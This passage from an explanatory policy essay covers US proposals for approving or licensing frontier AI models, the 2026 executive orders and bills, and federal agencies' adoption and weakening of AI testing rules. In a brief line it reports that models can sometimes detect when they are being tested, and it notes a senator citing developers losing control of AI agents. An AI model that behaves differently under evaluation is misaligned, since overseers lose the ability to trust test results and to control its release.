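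The most serious objection is that a general-purpose model has no stated use to approve. The AI Now Institute, which takes no position on whether to create a new agency, thinks the FDA's approach suits finished applications best. It says that identifying all the possible harms of the underlying models in advance may be intractable, and suggests that financial regulators' approach to systemic risk may be a better guide. It would still require documentation of those models, including their training data, so that others could evaluate the applications built on them. Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell raised similar doubts in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) because the product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, the risks can spread, and many different actors build and use a model. They did not rule out approval, and thought that better testing and experience with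 other kinds of regulation could make it more workable.

Salvador responds by borrowing from aircraft regulation instead. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies each type of plane against a list of requirements drawn up for it. Under his scheme for AI, a developer would need permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computation. The regulator would base its decision on the developer's safety and security measures and an estimate of how the model's abilities would grow. During training, the regulator would write a list of conditions for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would issue a card stating how the developer could deploy it and which safeguards had to stay in place.

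This addresses a weakness of the drug model, which requires approval only before sale. A company can use a powerful model internally, or have it stolen, without ever selling it. But Salvador admits that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements for safe release, or reliable experiments to show that a model meets each one. An approval scheme depends most on these two things, so without them the scheme gives a regulator a procedure to follow but not yet a sound basis for approving a model. Both have become harder to get now that models can sometimes detect when they are being tested.

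Critics also worry about cost. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom the AI Now Institute quotes, call licensing "a dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". Some of their best evidence comes from Javorsky, who supports approval. The number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell roughly eightyfold between 1950 and 2010. She attributes part of the decline to regulators, who are blamed for bad drugs but get little credit for good ones, and says the expense prices out many smaller companies. The figure does not isolate the effect of regulation, since the easiest drugs to discover may have come first.

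Salvador would limit the burden by covering only the few models that need very large investments, though he concedes that computation may be a poor way to identify the dangerous ones. Having only a few regulated companies also creates problems. The AI Now Institute warns about staff moving between regulator and industry, and about the leverage companies gain over the FDA by paying the fees that fund its reviews.

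Approval looks most practical for a product with one clear purpose, such as a sepsis alert, because a trial can measure whether patients do better. The proposals now before Congress concern general-purpose models instead.

### Approval in 2026

The executive branch acted first. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models (Roll Call, 2026). The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed the export controls on Anthropic. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and released it broadly only after officials agreed.

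The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing without authority from Congress. The think tank has long opposed the administration, but its main complaint is hard to dismiss: the government finalised its framework for these reviews in August and did not publish it. A drug company at least knows the standard it has to meet and can challenge a refusal in court. The center wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review.

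Several proposals in Congress would write testing into law, with varying force. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented on a framework that would require evaluation before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI could not block a release, however, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. The 1938 drug law also let companies go ahead if the FDA did not act in time, but it gave the FDA the power to block a drug.

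In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* on a Senate draft that would have let the government block releases, imposed a duty of care on AI companies, and overridden state AI laws. Two days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked senators for binding standards written by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further.

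Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to his press release, which Targeted News Service carried. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe it as a full licensing regime, in which an advanced model would need approval before release. They compare it with two other proposals:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. In its July version, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. This resembles the emergency power to suspend a drug's approval, without the approval.
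- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The evaluators would also test models before a company used them internally.

All three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. None had become law by early December. MONITOR is the closest to drug regulation because it requires permission in advance, although independent verification organisations would do the checking. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem because AI is changing so quickly.

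There is no sign that Schiff's bill was based on the Blueprint. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) argued for legislation by citing developers losing control of AI agents and Congress's failure to regulate social media. All three proposals address dangerous models rather than ineffective ones. In that respect they are closer to the 1938 drug law than to the 1962 one.

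## Reception, adoption by federal agencies, and the change of 2025

### Objections and defences

Critics called the Blueprint toothless because nobody had to follow it. In an article that Brookings republished in November 2022, Alex Engler replied that OSTP's work "was never going to have teeth". He argued that lasting rules and enforcement come from agencies with legal powers, so it was fairer to judge the Blueprint by what those agencies did.

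Engler found more activity than the critics had acknowledged. The Federal Trade Commission had proposed rules on commercial surveillance and had ordered companies to delete algorithms built on illegally gathered data. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had issued guidance on hiring software and disability. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had asserted that lenders must explain why they refused credit, even when an AI system made the decision. But he found no action on the algorithms that determine what many students pay for college, and very little on employers' surveillance of their workers. He was writing seven weeks after the Blueprint's launch, so his list mostly shows what agencies were already willing to do.

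The worst gap was in law enforcement. Engler thought the allowances in the Blueprint's disclaimer made a non-binding document "especially nonbinding" for the police. No law enforcement official spoke at the launch, and he doubted that federal police would limit their use of facial recognition unless ordered to. This criticism is harder to answer than the general one that the Blueprint was unenforceable, because Lander and Nelson had cited wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors to help justify the project, and the president could have ordered federal police to limit their use of the technology, which OSTP had no power to do.

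Engler defended the Blueprint as a first step towards pressing slower agencies to act on AI, which he thought only the White House could do. He preferred rules written sector by sector, partly because agencies could build up expertise one problem at a time, but some had barely started. In December 2020, OMB had asked agencies to document how their regulatory powers might apply to AI, and only the Department of Health and Human Services gave a meaningful answer. The Energy Department replied that it had no information, although it regulates the efficiency of appliances that increasingly rely on AI. Engler regretted that the Blueprint came without a list of next steps.

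Business groups had different objections. In its *Letter to Director Prabhakar* (2022), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained to OSTP's new director, Arati Prabhakar, that the office's only formal request for information had concerned biometrics. This is true, although OSTP had also held public panels on wider subjects. The Chamber found the definition of an automated system so broad that companies could not tell what it covered, and thought OSTP had confused data privacy with AI. It also called unfiltered access for journalists and outside auditors "pointless" without agreed standards for auditing AI.

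That last objection goes too far, since the Michigan researchers did not need an auditing standard to expose the failure of Epic's sepsis model. The objection is stronger when the results are less clear, because two auditors with different methods could reach opposite conclusions about the same product, and the company would not know which auditor to satisfy.

Two Republican committee chairmen in the House, Frank Lucas of the Science Committee and James Comer of the Oversight Committee, wrote to Prabhakar on 19 January 2023, according to ExecutiveGov. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was about to publish its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that Congress had told it to write. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Seek Answers on OSTP’s AI Bill of Rights* reports that the chairmen argued the Blueprint conflicted with the framework on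 "fundamental issues", including the definition of AI and the principles for trustworthy systems. They praised NIST for working openly with many interested parties, as OK Energy Today's *Rep. Lucas charges White House with ignoring congressional AI standards* (2023) records. They asked 17 questions, by the count of Inside Cybersecurity's *House GOP committee leaders press White House on potential policy conflicts*, including whether OSTP had coordinated with NIST at all.

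Prabhakar answered that both documents had critical roles in managing risk and that the two offices worked closely together. According to FedScoop, a news site about government technology, she added that both would protect intellectual property when outsiders evaluated a system.

The conflict between the Blueprint and NIST's framework looks smaller than the chairmen suggested. A committee spokesperson told FedScoop that the main concern was the differing definitions, but the Blueprint deliberately avoids defining AI, and a company could follow both documents. NIST's framework also lists validity, reliability and safety as characteristics of a trustworthy system, which is close to the Blueprint's first principle. The chairmen's criticism of the process was stronger, because one administration had issued two voluntary guides within four months, in different vocabularies, and left companies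 to reconcile them.

### What departments did in the first year

From October 2023, Lage, Pruitt and Arnold searched the public records of the 15 federal departments for mentions of the Blueprint and for work in line with its principles (*Who Followed the Blueprint?*, 2024). Five departments had mentioned it: Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs. Twelve had done work that fitted at least one principle, but the researchers could not show that the Blueprint had caused any of it.

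Much of that work predated the Blueprint or followed from an earlier order. The Department of Health and Human Services had published a guide to trustworthy AI in September 2021, and the Energy Department had released one on AI risks in August 2022. The Treasury appointed an official for responsible AI in December 2022 to comply with Executive Order 13960. The researchers judged the Blueprint's effect "limited to non-existent" and suspected that such orders, and public concern after the release of ChatGPT, had influenced departments more.

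Their method probably understates the Blueprint's effect somewhat. They acknowledge that officials who follow voluntary advice have no reason to cite it, and they did not systematically examine independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, where Engler had found some of the most concrete work. Still, if the Blueprint had changed much, more than five departments would probably have mentioned it within a year.

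### From advice to binding rules

*Democrats Seek to Make “AI Bill of Rights” Binding*, an article in the conservative magazine The New American, reports that some Democrats in Congress asked the White House to make the Blueprint binding through a forthcoming executive order. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, counted more than 100 requirements for agencies in the order (GAO (2025)). One required OMB to set minimum practices for agencies' own use of AI and named the Blueprint and the NIST framework as sources.

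On 28 March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which set minimum practices for federal agencies. The practices applied when an AI system's output was a principal basis for a decision or action that affected people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to adopt them or stop using the system.

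The process closely followed the first principle. An agency had to write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, risks, data and expected benefits, which had to be measurable where possible. It then had to test the system in conditions as close as possible to real use. Someone at the agency who had not helped develop the system had to review the assessment and test results. After launch, the agency had to monitor performance and carry out a human review at least once a year, with new tests.

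OMB also filled two of the gaps that OSTP had left. It made the agency using a system responsible for these steps even if a vendor had built the system. It also said that an agency should not use a system unless testing showed that the system would deliver its benefits and that the agency had sufficiently reduced the risks. For example, a Department of Veterans Affairs hospital that switched on sepsis alerts after a poor trial would have been ignoring an instruction from the White House.

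Like OSTP, OMB did not define the "acceptable level" of risk above which agencies had to stop using a system. Its version of independent evaluation was also much narrower. OSTP had wanted researchers, journalists and outside auditors to examine systems, while OMB accepted a review by a colleague from another office.

M-24-10 applied to federal police but made allowances for investigations. For example, agencies did not have to let people opt out of AI used solely for a criminal investigation, and they could delay notifying a suspect. Intelligence agencies were exempt from the minimum practices.

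### The replacement of M-24-10

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later signed Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The Blueprint was never government policy, so it did not need to be repealed, and neither order appears to have repealed it by name. Its page is still available in an archive of the Biden White House website.

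The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance of this kind, so M-24-10 needed a replacement. On 3 April 2025, OMB rescinded M-24-10 and issued M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which does not mention the Blueprint. The new memorandum merged the categories of rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one, high-impact AI, with a similar definition.

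| Requirement | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | No use unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | An official signs to accept the risk | Weakened |
| Pre-deployment testing | Conditions close to real use, and no use if results fall short | Tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes, with a plan to reduce risks | Weakened |
| Independent evaluation | An internal reviewer checks that the system works and is worth the risk | An internal reviewer sends comments to the official who accepts the risk | Weakened |
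| Ongoing monitoring | Human review and new tests at least once a year | Tests and periodic human review "where feasible" | Weakened |
| Stopping non-compliant use | By 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year | By 3 April 2026, with an exemption for limited pilots | Kept, with a later deadline |
| Waivers | The agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice for a particular system, with written reasons | The same | Kept |
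| Training and human oversight | Required | Required, in more general terms | Mostly kept |
| Appeals | Human review and a possible remedy | Human review and a chance to appeal | Kept |
| Public consultation | Agencies consult affected communities | Users and the public can send feedback | Weakened |
| Disparities between groups | Agencies test for them and reduce them | No separate test, though the assessment covers civil rights | Mostly dropped |
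| Notice | Agencies tell people about the AI and about adverse decisions | Only the public inventory of AI uses | Mostly dropped |
| Opting out | Where practicable | Only from pilots, when possible | Mostly dropped |

OMB kept more of the first principle than of the rest of the Blueprint. Most of what it dropped concerned discrimination, notice and human alternatives, while testing, assessment and monitoring all remain in some form. M-25-21 is closer to the principle than the memorandum it replaced on one point, because it requires the impact assessment to compare the system with the agency's existing process.

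The principle mainly lost the link between evidence and the decision to use a system. Under M-24-10, a system that failed its tests should not have gone into use. M-25-21 still requires an agency to stop using a system if it cannot properly reduce the risks, but a failed test does not by itself rule out use, and an official can sign to accept the remaining risk. OMB kept the requirement for appeals, but the loss of notice undermines it, since people are unlikely to appeal against an AI-assisted decision if they do not know that AI played a part.

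Agencies can also remove a use from the high-impact category more easily. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, such as patient diagnosis and the identification of criminal suspects. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could decide that such a use did not meet the definition, after a documented risk assessment, and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Now another appropriate official can decide, and must notify the chief AI officer in writing.

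### The deadline of April 2026

Agencies publish their AI uses in an annual inventory. The 2025 inventory listed 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year before, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). About half, 1,818, were deployed or being piloted, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). These figures are rough. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* puts the rise at only 69%, which implies a higher count for 2024, and warns that agencies report on themselves and are sometimes unsure what to include.

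When the deadline passed on 3 April 2026, FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had complied. The answers, reported in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, varied widely. The Department of Veterans Affairs had completed the compliance entries for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams, and had withdrawn four others from deployment. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every noncompliant use. NASA said its single high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had neither posted updated inventories nor replied.

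Some agencies avoided the requirements by reclassifying their systems as not high-impact. The Energy Department did this with two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. These decisions may well be right, since an AI office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights.

Hiring tools are harder to classify. The government's personnel office advised in August that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Yet OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes pre-employment screening. The two positions are consistent only if the AI's output is not a principal basis for the decision, which is difficult to verify when a tool has ranked the applications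 a recruiter reads.

Waivers were rare. The Energy Department issued one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, waiving independent review for a document search tool that it did not classify as high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries, an analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that waivers could become more common. He also noted that agencies had been working on similar practices since March 2024, which makes missing the deadline harder to excuse.

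Homeland Security's revised directive on AI, in force since September 2026, lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). Waivers must be consistent with the law and governmentwide policy, so OMB's limits should still apply. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology argued that a rule with a built-in way to turn it off is not a rule, and objected that the officer needs no independent review and does not have to notify Congress or the public.

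The department uses some of the government's most contested AI, including Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph people and identify them by biometric matching. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that government auditors found in February that the department's inventory contained the required information, but that the entries give little detail about how well immigration enforcement tools perform. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department has missed even the administration's minimal standards. The auditors' finding is the more worrying of the two for the first principle, because it means an agency can fill in every required field without showing the public that a system works.

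Audits elsewhere found similar weaknesses. The Treasury's inspector general for tax found inconsistencies in how the Internal Revenue Service tracks its checks on data quality in high-impact models, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). OMB is partly at fault because its guidance did not clearly explain how to evaluate and audit systems that handle sensitive information, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* (2026).

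Staffing may become the bigger problem. In October, an IT official at the Agriculture Department said cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable," according to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026). M-25-21 still requires human oversight of high-impact AI, and neither a waiver nor a new label would provide the staff for it.

### Testing beyond the agencies

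M-25-21 covers only the AI that agencies use. In June 2026, through Executive Order 14409, the administration asked the companies that build the most capable models to take part in voluntary reviews, giving the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, describes this as a sharp change of position. The order's stated concern is national security, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that security agencies could get early access to the models with the strongest cyber abilities.

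This brings back pre-deployment testing, but for a narrower purpose than OSTP intended. A model could pass a review of its hacking abilities and still give patients bad advice or wrongly flag benefit claims as fraud. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that the country should rely on verifiable evidence about such systems rather than trust in institutions.

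In the Philippines, House Bills 2827 and 3195 reuse the Blueprint's five principles. If enacted, the bills would give the first principle the force of law, which it has never had in the United States.
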